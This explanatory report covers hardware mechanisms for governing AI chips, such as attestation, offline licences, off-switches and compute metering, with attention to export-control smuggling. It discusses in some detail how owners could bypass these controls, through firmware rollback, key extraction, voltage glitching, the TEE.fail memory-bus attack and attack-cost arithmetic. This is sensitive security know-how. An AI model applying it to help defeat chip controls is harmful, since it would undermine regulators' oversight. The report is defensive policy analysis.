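# On-chip governance of AI compute: resistance to tampering and coverage of different accelerators

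## What are on-chip governance mechanisms, and what could make them fail?

On-chip governance mechanisms are functions in an AI chip's hardware or firmware that report or restrict how its owner uses it, to help enforce a rule. For example, a chip might respond to timed signals so that a regulator can tell roughly where it is, lose most of its speed when a licence expires, or count the calculations it has performed. Most of these mechanisms are still only proposals. Their most immediate use would be to enforce the United States' export controls on AI chips. Later, states might also use them to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

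A criminal case in California shows why export controls are hard to enforce. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling more than $300 million of computer hardware to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment cites one order of 27 servers, with Nvidia H100 chips inside, for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed the servers going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors allege, a co-conspirator told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone on to China. Shipping them to Malaysia required no export licence, while shipping them to China did, and the accused had allegedly given manufacturers false papers about the final users. (The licensing gap has since narrowed: by December, as EconoTimes'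 *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reported, the Commerce Department had said that it would require licences for advanced chips going to five countries, with an exception.)

After such a server is exported, its seller depends on what the buyer chooses to disclose. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says exporters and officials have "no reliable means of understanding who is in possession of AI chips" after export. Checks before the sale sometimes work. In a case the Justice Department announced in 2026, a chip maker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand for the chips in 600 servers, and the buyer never completed the purchase. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials think Nvidia should have noticed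 that a Bangkok company lacked the data centre space for the roughly $2.5 billion of servers it had bought. Nvidia disputes that view. The conspirators in that case allegedly used a hair dryer to peel stickers off real products and put them on dummy servers to show compliance officers. One of the accused, a co-founder of the server company Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. A reply that a chip signs with its own secret key should be much harder to fake than stickers or customs papers, which is a large part of the appeal of putting the check on the chip.

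### Accelerators, clusters and compute

An accelerator is a chip, with its memory and board, built to run AI computations quickly. These computations mostly involve multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and AMD sell. Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Another kind is the wafer-scale chip, which takes up most of a disc of silicon that would normally yield dozens of chips.

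Accelerators are rarely used alone. A circuit board called a baseboard connects up to eight GPUs, according to The Wire China's account of another smuggling case, and sits in a server alongside ordinary processors that feed it data. If each of the 27 servers in the California case held one full baseboard, the order included 216 accelerators. Fast links join servers into a cluster. Training one of the most capable AI models takes a cluster of thousands of accelerators or more, all exchanging intermediate results.

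Policy researchers call the processing power that such clusters supply "compute", and they consider it convenient to regulate. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from an engineer's perspective, Samar Ansari (2026) of the University of Chester adopts the argument from earlier policy work that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because a large training run needs buildings and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because a government can keep advanced chips from a buyer, which is easier while only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced logic chips. It is quantifiable because one can count arithmetic operations, whereas the worth of a dataset or an algorithm is harder to measure. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.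 If an accelerator sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible round figure for an H100, ten thousand of them would reach that threshold in about 29 days.

However, the count's accuracy depends on its source. The European, American and British arrangements that Ansari reviews all relied on developers' self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to check them. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold misses more models with that ability over time.

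### The security features already on the chip

Nearly all the proposals build on features that chip makers introduced for other reasons. One is the signing of firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip's basic functions, such as setting the clock speed of a graphics card and starting up its memory. The maker usually signs firmware digitally with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the maker produced the file and that nobody has changed it since.

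Each time the chip starts, secure boot uses a small piece of fixed code to check the firmware's signature and halts the process if the check fails. On an iPhone, a security module ensures that only legitimate firmware and operating systems run. Manufacturers often add rollback protection, which stops an owner from going back to an older version that has a valid signature but a known flaw.

These checks depend on the root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds its secret keys. Nvidia fuses these keys into the H100 during manufacture. Somebody who extracted the keys from one chip could sign false statements that appear to come from that chip.

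Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it is running. A verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware, combines it with the number and signs the result. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's records and compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass off a recording of an old answer as a current one. Google uses this type of system to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

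Confidential computing isolates a workload from the machine's operator and provides an attestation that the isolation is in place. A hospital could use it to analyse patient records on a rented server without letting the cloud company read them. In the H100, the isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, is on the accelerator itself.

Reusing these features for governance is difficult because the threat is different. Google owns the chips it checks, and the hospital mainly needs protection from other people's software. In export control, the possible attacker owns the chip, can keep it in a private laboratory, and can spend as much time attacking it as its value justifies. Ansari quotes a RAND report as saying that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

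### Where the proposals came from, and how ready they are

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that firmware on AI chips should save periodic snapshots of a model during training, for inspectors to examine later. Two reports developed the wider idea in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published on 8 January, introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms". Ten days later RAND, a research institute that does much work for the US government, published a working paper on the same subject by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. Later work, including *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), often uses the name "hardware-enabled mechanisms" instead. Both reports were prompted by the Commerce Department, which had tightened its export controls in October 2023 and asked for technical solutions that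 would limit the training of large models. It added that it could exempt chips with such features from the controls, so a maker that built in a restriction might be able to sell more widely.

Five mechanisms recur in this literature.

In location verification, trusted servers at known locations send a chip a signal and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server.

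Under offline licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds an unexpired signed licence, which may run out after a set time or a set amount of computation. The chip does not need a constant connection. In RAND's version, its computing performance falls to 1% of the normal level when the licence expires.

Embedded off-switches are thousands of small security blocks spread across a chip. Each block controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs to function, and halts that circuitry unless the block receives periodic authorisation.

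In compute metering, the chip counts its operations, or related quantities such as memory traffic and power use, so that the owner can report a trustworthy figure. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware interfaces expose them.

Limits on chip-to-chip links let accelerators exchange data at full speed only within a fixed group. The chips' owner could still run most ordinary workloads but would struggle to use thousands of chips together for one large training run.

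Ansari rates 20 mechanisms, including these, on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have functional prototypes or production systems, while "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those rated "requires R&D" are technically plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to implementation.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What the rating depends on |
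|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Near-term | Holds for timing in software; a version in hardware with strong tamper resistance requires R&D |
| Offline licensing | Requires R&D | Applies where hardware enforces the licence |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D | New chips take years to design and longer to replace old ones |
| Compute metering | Requires R&D | Counters exist, but not ones that resist tampering |
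| Limits on chip-to-chip links | Speculative | Limits on cluster size from outside the chip are near-term |

None of the five reaches the top step. The mechanisms that do, such as cloud billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspection and export controls, work from outside the chip. Ansari based the ratings on published literature, so they would not reflect unpublished progress at a chip maker. Where sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view. But the ratings are broadly consistent with other assessments. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying chip location, anti-tamper hardware and enforcing usage restrictions among the problems still to solve.

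CNAS was more hopeful about licences, and suggested that firmware updates could soon bring an early version to exported chips. But it offered that version only as an extra precaution, and agreed that the hardware needed hardening before anyone relied on it against a determined owner. It estimated that the hardening would take leading firms 18 months to four years. Ansari, citing the same report, adds four years for the new chips to become widespread, which makes a total of five and a half to eight years from the start of the work.

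In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, though both chambers still had to pass the package (Maggie Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee version of March 2026, which defines the term broadly enough to include periodic audits at the buyer's site. Under that version, the government could in principle carry out the act without any new function on the chip.

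Accounts differ on whether makers could meet a stricter reading. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, has since said that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. This is one legislator's recollection, and it concerns whether Nvidia could build the feature, not whether the feature would withstand an owner's attempts to spoof it.

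### Bypass, absence and unreadable reports

A covered chip is one that carries a working mechanism that the verifier can check. Suppose that 70% of the accelerators in use carry a mechanism, and that the verifier can read the reports from 80% of those. Even if nobody defeats any of the mechanisms, the rule covers only 56% of accelerators. A chip is not covered if it has no mechanism, if its mechanism doesn't work, or if the verifier can't check it. Stronger tamper resistance helps only with the second problem.

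**Bypass** occurs when the owner defeats the mechanism and uses the chip in a way that the mechanism should have prevented or revealed. The owner may exploit a flaw in the firmware or physically tamper with the hardware. The severity depends largely on whether the attack is reusable, meaning that it works on many chips at little added cost. A firmware flaw shared by every chip of one model could allow a bypass on all of them, but a method that requires a laboratory to open each chip separately would be of little use to someone who needs thousands.

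People in the field also disagree about how much bypass is acceptable. The design memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) argues that governments can impose such rules effectively only if they can be sure that no credible effort would get around them, so a single credible method of bypass counts as failure. Ansari distinguishes between commercial attackers, better-resourced groups and states. For states, Ansari thinks it is enough if tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find, so a state that opens its own chips and gets caught has not defeated the system.

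On-chip governance can fail through **absence**, when a chip never had a mechanism. Using such a chip to escape a rule is avoidance, and it requires no technical skill because there is nothing to defeat. CNAS argued in January 2024 that few governments would need to agree to equip all of the most advanced AI chips, because a few allied countries hold the whole supply chain. But that would not cover chips already in use. Engadget, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that US officials think more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors have already been smuggled into China. A mechanism on future models would not affect those chips, and a smuggler has no reason to install a firmware update that adds one. Chips from makers beyond the allied countries' reach would also be left out. Nvidia now says that progress at the Chinese company Huawei means Chinese buyers have no need to smuggle, although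 Nvidia has a commercial interest in that argument.

A verifier may be unable to interpret reports from another maker's chip, even if the chip's mechanism is sound and nobody has attacked it. To read an attestation, the verifier needs the maker's public keys, a list of approved firmware, and an understanding of what the reported quantities mean. For example, accelerators spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. If one maker counts that as one operation and another counts it as two, their meters will differ by a factor of two for identical work. The detailed engineering in this literature mainly concerns the H100, so it is of little help to a regulator trying to read reports from a TPU or a Huawei chip. A government can order its own makers to publish what a verifier needs, but it can't order foreign makers to do so. Even if a foreign maker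 cooperated, the government would have to trust that nobody with access to the maker's signing keys was using them to certify false reports.

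## How strong does the protection have to be, and how strong is it today?

No chip resists every attack, so the protection a mechanism needs depends on who would attack it and what they would gain. A company that wants to avoid a licence fee will spend less on an attack than an intelligence agency would.

### Three kinds of attacker

The weakest attackers in Ansari's classification are commercial firms trying to avoid the cost of a licence or a duty to report. He expects them to work mainly through software. They might change the firmware on a chip that checks signatures poorly, disguise one kind of computation as another, or exploit a bug in the code that checks licences. An attack that works on one chip is easy to copy to others of the same model. However, signed firmware and secure boot address this kind of attack, and makers have been improving them for years. In the Nvidia white paper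 *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nertney (2023) describes how the company began to authenticate firmware in its V100 chip, then encrypted the firmware in the T4 so that attackers could not easily study it for flaws. The generation before the H100 added a separate component to check that the firmware was still valid.

A well-resourced group in a country that tolerates it could also attack the hardware. It might use commercially available equipment to infer a chip's secret key from small variations in power use, or to disturb the chip's voltage so that a licence check gives the wrong answer. Ansari calls these attacks "selective rather than industrial", since someone needs physical access to the chips. The attacks would scale much better if a secret taken from one chip unlocked others, which is a good reason to give every chip its own key. Nvidia does this with the H100 and, according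 to Nertney, destroys all other copies of each private key during manufacture.

States may have laboratories like those chip makers use to analyse failed products, where specialists can open a chip, read signals inside it and rewire its circuits. Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state. He is more worried that a state might insert a hidden weakness while a chip is being designed, packaged or manufactured, because every chip in the production run would then carry it. Doing so requires influence over the supply chain, and countries under American export controls mostly lack that influence for American chips. However, a treaty partner might reasonably suspect the United States of inserting such a weakness.

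Ansari wants a mechanism that firms and groups would find more expensive to bypass than to comply with, but he would settle for traces of tampering when the attacker is a state. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* sets the more demanding goal of protecting against physical attacks by well-resourced actors, potentially including states.

Attackers differ in how much they mind being caught, as well as in their resources. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A covert adversary cheats only if it can hide it, while an open one cheats even if it will be caught. Someone who buys smuggled chips in a country that refuses inspections may have no more money than an ordinary firm, but has no reason to worry about leaving traces of tampering, because no inspector will see them. The same is true of a state that has signed no agreement.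 So the more lenient standard for states suits a treaty whose members accept inspections, but is of little use for enforcing export controls against a country that refuses them.

### When an attack pays

Suppose that an attack costs F to develop and then c for each chip. If the attacker uses it on N chips, it costs F/N + c per chip. It pays when

F/N + c < v

where v is the value to the attacker of using one chip without restrictions, over and above what the chip is worth under the rule.

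For example, F might be $10 million, N 10,000 and v $30,000. (The servers in the California smuggling case cost about $35,000 per accelerator, if each held eight.) The development cost is then $1,000 a chip. A reusable attack with a c of $2,000 costs $3,000 a chip, a tenth of what it yields, and leaves the attacker $270 million better off. An attack that needs $50,000 of laboratory work on each chip costs $51,000 a chip, more than the $30,000 it yields. Using it on more chips would not make it profitable, because the cost per chip can never fall below $50,000.

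Development cost is a weak defence by itself when chips are this valuable. The reusable attack breaks even at 358 chips, and would still break even at 715 if F doubled to $20 million. A skilled group could also sell its attack to many firms that couldn't develop one themselves, and N would then be the total number of chips those firms own. Published research can also lower F for later attackers. The distinction between Ansari's commercial firms and his better-resourced groups may therefore not last long once an attack exists.

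Raising c is more effective, because the attack doesn't pay at any scale if c exceeds v. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, aims for this with thousands of separate security blocks that an attacker would have to defeat. Ansari doubts that the blocks, at about 40,000 transistors each, have room for defences against voltage disturbance and power measurement. But 10,000 such blocks would use only 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors, so larger blocks seem feasible in terms of space. The extra power and design effort, which Ansari also mentions, may be the harder problem. A weakness shared by all the blocks would also remove much of the benefit of having thousands.

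A defence can raise c even if it often fails. Suppose that half of all attempts at the $2,000 attack ruin the chip, and that a replacement costs $30,000. For each success, the attacker pays on average for two attempts ($4,000) and one ruined chip ($30,000), plus $1,000 towards development, for a total of $35,000. At that cost, an attack that was very profitable would no longer be profitable.

Makers can also reduce what the attacker gains by repairing flaws quickly. If the $30,000 of value accumulates evenly over three years and the maker repairs the flaw after three months, the attack yields $2,500 a chip, less than the $3,000 it costs. CNAS proposes a security module that would block a chip from operating until its owner installed the repaired firmware. But an owner who has already taken control of the module may be able to refuse the repair, so quick repairs work better for chips that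 nobody has attacked yet.

The inequality is less informative about states, because v need not be close to the market price. A government that badly wanted chips it could not buy might value unrestricted use at $60,000 a chip, and then even the laboratory attack would be worth its cost. The government's main constraint might be time, since a laboratory that treated ten chips a day would need 1,000 days to treat 10,000, and by then the chips would be well behind the newest ones.

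All these calculations need an estimate of c for a real chip, and the published governance proposals offer little basis for one. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of existing AI chips. The prize would also give some indication of how much work an attack takes.

### When inspection can replace prevention

A chip may not need to withstand an attack if its owner fears the consequences of being caught. Suppose that the 10,000 altered chips make up 1% of a stock of a million, and an inspector examines 300 chips chosen at random. Each has a 99% chance of being intact, so the chance that all 300 are intact is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip after examining 0.03% of the stock.

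This could be enough to deter the reusable attack, which gained its user $270 million. With a 95% chance of discovery, a penalty of about $284 million would cancel the expected gain. Confiscating all 10,000 altered chips, at $30,000 each, would cost the owner more, at $300 million, but the inspector would first have to find the rest.

The result depends mainly on the share of chips that the owner has altered, and hardly at all on the size of the stock. It also assumes that the inspector recognises every altered chip in the sample. The chances look quite different if either number is lower:

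| Share of chips altered | Chance of recognising an altered chip | Chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 78% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 3% |

The sample must be random. An owner who can predict or influence the inspector's choice will keep the altered chips out of it, and the chance of discovery falls to zero however many chips the inspector examines. The same happens if the inspector chooses from a list written by the owner that omits the altered chips. A list based on the maker's sales records would be safer. CNAS says that on-chip mechanisms need both inspections and some way of tracking who owns the chips. Even with a reliable list, an owner might show the inspector decoy chips in place of the altered ones.

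Tampering must also leave traces that the inspector can recognise, which is the purpose of tamper-evident construction. An attack that works entirely through software will leave the chip's casing looking untouched, so a visual examination will not detect it. An inspector who wrongly flags 1% of intact chips would have a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm when checking about 300 chips from an owner who had altered none. A suspicious chip would therefore need a more thorough examination before anyone accused its owner.

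Finally, inspectors need access to every place the chips might be. If one data centre is closed to inspectors, the owner can put all the altered chips there. Nor can they check chips smuggled into a country that admits no inspectors. CNAS therefore recommended tamper-evidence as an intermediate step where occasional inspections are possible, followed by stronger hardware to reduce the need for inspections.

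Inspectors also need access early enough to catch a bypass before training finishes. Ten thousand H100s could reach the European threshold in about a month, so an annual inspection might discover the bypass long after the owner had finished training the model. The owner could still face a penalty, but the model would already exist. If a rule aims to stop a particular model from being trained at all, inspections after training cannot replace prevention.

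The case in the last row of the table is especially dangerous. If an owner could use the keys from one chip to sign false reports for 10,000 chips, they would have to alter only that one, and an inspector who examined 300 chips would have a 3% chance of finding it. Unique keys help here too, because a verifier that expects one identity per chip can notice when two machines use the same one, and can stop accepting a key it knows to be stolen.

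### What today's chips are meant to withstand

The strongest relevant protection on accelerators now in use is confidential computing, which makers designed mainly for shared clouds. Nertney lists software attacks, attempts to restore old software and "basic physical attacks" among the threats that Nvidia meant to counter on the H100. Nertney's example of a basic physical attack is attaching a device to the server's data connections to record the traffic. "Sophisticated physical attacks" are out of scope, as are attacks that only stop the customer from using the machine.

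A cloud customer can accept those exclusions, because if their server stops responding, they know something is wrong and can move the work elsewhere. But a regulator who stops receiving reports from a chip in another country no longer knows what the chip is doing, unless it stops working when it stops reporting.

The H100's confidential mode is also optional. Nertney describes three settings, one of which turns off all the confidential protections, and the software that manages the server sets the mode. This is sensible in a cloud, because the customer can ask for proof that the protection is on before sending any data. An owner that runs only its own workloads has no such customer and can leave the protection off. To enforce a rule, the chip would have to make some protected function compulsory.

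Compute metering also conflicts with confidentiality. A meter could use the H100's performance counters, but Nvidia disables them in full confidential mode because they could reveal something about the customer's work. A separate mode for software developers leaves them accessible. To let a chip report its total computation while keeping the workload private, its maker would have to change this arrangement, perhaps by reporting only totals over long periods.

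The H100 also depends on the server's main processor. Data is encrypted as it travels between the two, but in the server's memory it relies on protection from the processor maker. Nvidia's stated goal was to prevent recording devices on the memory connections from leaking data or code, but the processor makers had not promised protection against such devices. Intel says its memory encryption provides "limited confidentiality protection" against attackers with physical capabilities, and doesn't stop them from changing data or replaying old data. For this limit, Intel cites a document it published in 2021, two years before Nvidia's white paper.

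Other accounts of the processors describe the same boundary. According to Google's review of Intel's TDX 1.5, the feature that isolates a customer's virtual machine, TDX mainly protects against a malicious or compromised host, such as the operating system or the software that manages virtual machines. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that both Intel and AMD exclude sophisticated physical attacks, so users have to trust the machine's location, even though an attestation gives no details about it.

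RAND's report, which Ansari quotes, similarly found that the accelerator's existing protections make circumvention somewhat harder but don't fully prevent it. It called for more research into keeping mechanisms secure when an adversary has the chip.

Outsiders have trouble checking how far the H100's protection extends beyond what Nvidia promises. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct the design from scattered sources and its own experiments, and filled some gaps with what it calls "well-reasoned speculations". A foreign government deciding whether to trust a report from an Nvidia chip would face the same difficulty unless Nvidia gave it more information.

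### TEE.fail and the makers' replies

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys from server processors using physical access to the server and equipment costing under $1,000. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reported that the attack also undermined GPU attestation, because Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the processor's protected area. The Hacker News (2025) wrote at the time that there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

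The low cost matters most for governance. An owner with thousands of accelerators could easily afford $1,000, and the work did not require a government laboratory. Physical attacks that Ansari associates with well-resourced groups can therefore be within reach of much smaller ones, at least where the maker never tried to stop them.

However, the stolen keys came from the processors, not from the GPU, which holds separate keys that Nvidia burns in. The attack faked assurances that computing was protected, but it did not unlock a function that a chip had been blocking. It is therefore strong evidence against mechanisms whose reports depend on the server's processor, but much weaker evidence about an off-switch inside the accelerator, which would not rely on the processor to confirm its state and would have to be tested separately.

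Intel says the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD also considers them out of scope, so it plans no mitigations (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). In statements to Ars Technica, AMD pointed to the other layers of security in a modern data centre, and Nvidia said that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to GPUs (Goodin, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, 2025).

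These replies are reasonable for the cloud. A large cloud company guards its buildings, and to carry out the attack its staff would have to conspire against its customers. In export control, though, the regulator suspects the operator, who also controls the guards. Nvidia's answer would still help if the operator is trusted but its employees might be dishonest, or if the data centre admits outside monitors.

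Intel's spokesman also gave Goodin an economic reason, saying that fully addressing physical attacks on memory would involve "significant trade-offs to Total Cost of Ownership", the overall cost of buying and running the machines. Cloud customers have shown limited willingness to pay for protection against their own provider's engineers. A government that wanted this protection for enforcement would probably have to require it or offer chip makers something in return, such as permission to export.

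### Fixes and newer chips

A chip maker may repair a flaw that it considers out of scope, especially if a firmware update can fix it. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw in its security processor's firmware that an attacker could exploit only with physical access. AMD still issued mitigations, which it called an extra layer of defence, with updates for several server processors dated December 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* likewise lists mitigations, released or planned, for a flaw that someone with administrator rights over the machine could exploit.

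The weakness behind TEE.fail is harder to remove. No update to the processor's internal code can repair the memory encryption, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain network that uses confidential computing. If that is right, the weakness will last as long as the hardware. Buying a newer processor may not avoid it either, since Intel's list of affected products includes its Xeon 6 line as well as two earlier generations. Some of these chips have a mode that checks whether anyone has altered the data in memory. Intel recommends this mode against a related kind of attack but does not claim that it stops TEE.fail.

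In its security report, Intel (2026) advertises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads through TDX Connect, which extends the processor's protected area to attached devices such as accelerators. This could help with cloud work that spans a processor and several GPUs. But Intel's claim is not evidence that TDX Connect can enforce a rule against the server's owner.

Intel's more direct response to physical attacks is a way to record who owns a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026), a draft technical standard, describes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. A verifier matches the machine identity in that statement to the one in the machine's attestation. If the owner is a cloud company with well-guarded buildings, the customer has some reason to think that nobody has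 tampered with the machine. Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* says ownership endorsements specifically address physical attacks.

They do so by changing whom the verifier trusts, without changing the hardware. In the draft by Bronk and colleagues, a machine's owner, a cloud provider or a manager of many machines provides the signature instead of Intel. A dishonest owner could truthfully declare that a server was its own and then attack it. The statement may also go out of date. Intel's software for producing endorsements gives them a default life of five years. The draft recommends shorter periods and says that the expiry date is the only standing limit on an outdated endorsement. A server resold or smuggled in its first year could keep its old owner's endorsement for four more years.

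Adoption had barely begun when the Ritual engineer wrote *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Intel had not yet shipped the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent. The blockchain networks that published responses to these attacks either already restricted membership to approved operators or began to do so, instead of relying on attestation alone. A government that copied them would allow chip sales only to operators it trusted, which export licensing already tries to do.

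## Can licences and off-switches keep a chip from running without permission?

An export licence has no effect on the chip itself, which works for whoever ends up with it. Offline licensing would make the chip depend on a signed licence file that a regulator has to keep renewing. A smuggled chip would run until its last licence expired and then stop, without anyone having to find it.

### How an offline licence works

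*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple licensing scheme that a maker could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, the licence's serial number, and the number of clock cycles (ticks of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step) that the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a data-centre GPU. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key.

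When the chip starts, secure boot confirms that the firmware is genuine. The firmware then looks for a stored licence and checks that the regulator signed it, that its identity number matches the chip's, that its allowance is reasonable (not negative, for instance), and that its serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before. If the licence passes, the firmware records the serial number and then adds the allowed cycles to a meter. If it added the cycles first, an owner who interrupted the recording could use the same licence repeatedly.

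The meter counts down while the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops, checks for another licence, and computes nothing until it has one.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the design only has to switch a chip on or off. The licence therefore limits how long a chip runs but not what it does. A company could train a prohibited model on licensed chips, and the regulator could use this mechanism only to refuse the next licence.

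The chip doesn't need a constant connection, so its owner can send the regulator a list of identity numbers, by email if necessary, and load the licences that come back. Petrie suggests makers could distribute the licences from their existing servers but should not decide who gets them, because they might be reluctant to refuse a customer and risk bad publicity.

However, a licence specifies a chip but not its location. A front company in a permitted country could apply for licences and forward the files to wherever it had sent the chips. Petrie notes that smugglers would have to file false applications to do this, and that a regulator whose inspectors found chips missing could stop licensing them. This makes smuggling riskier, because smugglers have to keep deceiving the regulator for as long as the chips are in use. But catching the deception still requires an inspection or proof of the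 chip's location.

### What the firmware version depends on

The licence check is only as strong as the security features that protect it. If a chip does not verify its firmware, the owner can install a version without the check. That version is easy to copy to other chips, so the cost per chip in the previous section's inequality would be close to zero.

If a chip verifies firmware but lacks rollback protection, its owner can avoid licensing without modifying anything, by reinstalling a genuine version that the maker signed before licensing began. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up and that sets the oldest version the chip will accept. On a chip already in use, someone has to raise the counter after installing the new firmware. Until then, the chip will still accept the old version. Petrie would therefore ask owners for an attestation that they have raised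 the counter, though makers may first have to add its value to the attestation report.

Rollback protection doesn't help if the newest version on the chip is flawed. A regulator could refuse new licences until the chip attests that the flaw is fixed, but this wouldn't work if the flaw lets the chip run without a licence.

The chip has to remember which licences it has used, so it needs secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off and which the owner can't easily alter. The owner could erase a record kept in ordinary flash memory. Even if the record were signed, the owner could restore an earlier copy that also has a valid signature. Petrie's preferred solution is tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, which some rollback counters also use.

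These fuses may be scarce. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product documentation that the H100 has the essential features, but could not tell how much secure memory is free, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If a chip had 100 and burned one for each licence, each licence would have to run for about 18 days for the bits to last five years. The chip also loses the rest of its licence when it powers down, so a chip that restarted every week would use up all 100 bits in less than two years. Longer licences would not prevent that loss, and they would make a regulator wait longer to cut somebody off.

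A chip without such memory could prevent reuse with a fresh random number, as attestation does. The chip would generate the number at start-up, the owner would send it to the regulator, and the regulator would return a signed authorisation for that number only. This would also make licences hard to stockpile. In the stored version, an owner who saved up a year's worth could ignore a regulator's refusal for a year, so Petrie suggests asking for proof that the chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. With fresh numbers, however, every restart requires an exchange with the regulator, which would be a nuisance for a data centre with no outside connection.

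The chip's identity number must also be hard to change. Otherwise the owner could give thousands of chips the same number and run them all on one licence.

Petrie estimated that a chip maker could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, but warned that the estimate was rough because only makers have the necessary details of their chips. Even the robust version would be open to physical attack. It has one meter, one licence check and one way of halting the chip, and disabling any of them would defeat the mechanism. Tampering would be harder if the firmware compared several meter readings and discarded the remaining allowance when they disagreed. Petrie defends the design on the grounds that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it on a chip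 with a licence check.

### Slowing the chip down instead

RAND's variant leaves an unlicensed chip with 1% of its normal performance. Ten thousand H100s that could reach the European threshold in about 29 days at full performance would need about eight years at that speed. An owner would need a million unlicensed chips to match ten thousand licensed ones.

For large-scale training, slowing an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed is nearly as restrictive as stopping it completely. The slowdown may be easier on honest owners, since a chip that still runs can be diagnosed and relicensed after an administrative mistake. But it is no harder to bypass than a complete halt if the same firmware enforces both.

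RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that, as Ansari describes it, controls access to a processor's features. CNAS likens operating licences to the product keys that unlock proprietary software. These precedents show that customers will accept hardware whose functions depend on a licence, but not that the licence would stop someone who has no legal way to buy one. A business that doesn't want to pay Intel for a feature can usually do without it, whereas an AI accelerator is almost worthless to its owner without a licence, which gives them a stronger reason to look for a bypass.

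### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Graphics cards provide a closer precedent. In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast some of its consumer cards could mine cryptocurrency (earn digital money by performing huge numbers of calculations). According to *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, an announcement of research grants, Nvidia did this to keep cards available for gamers, and standard hardware security features enforce the limit. Nvidia also offered miners a separate line of products.

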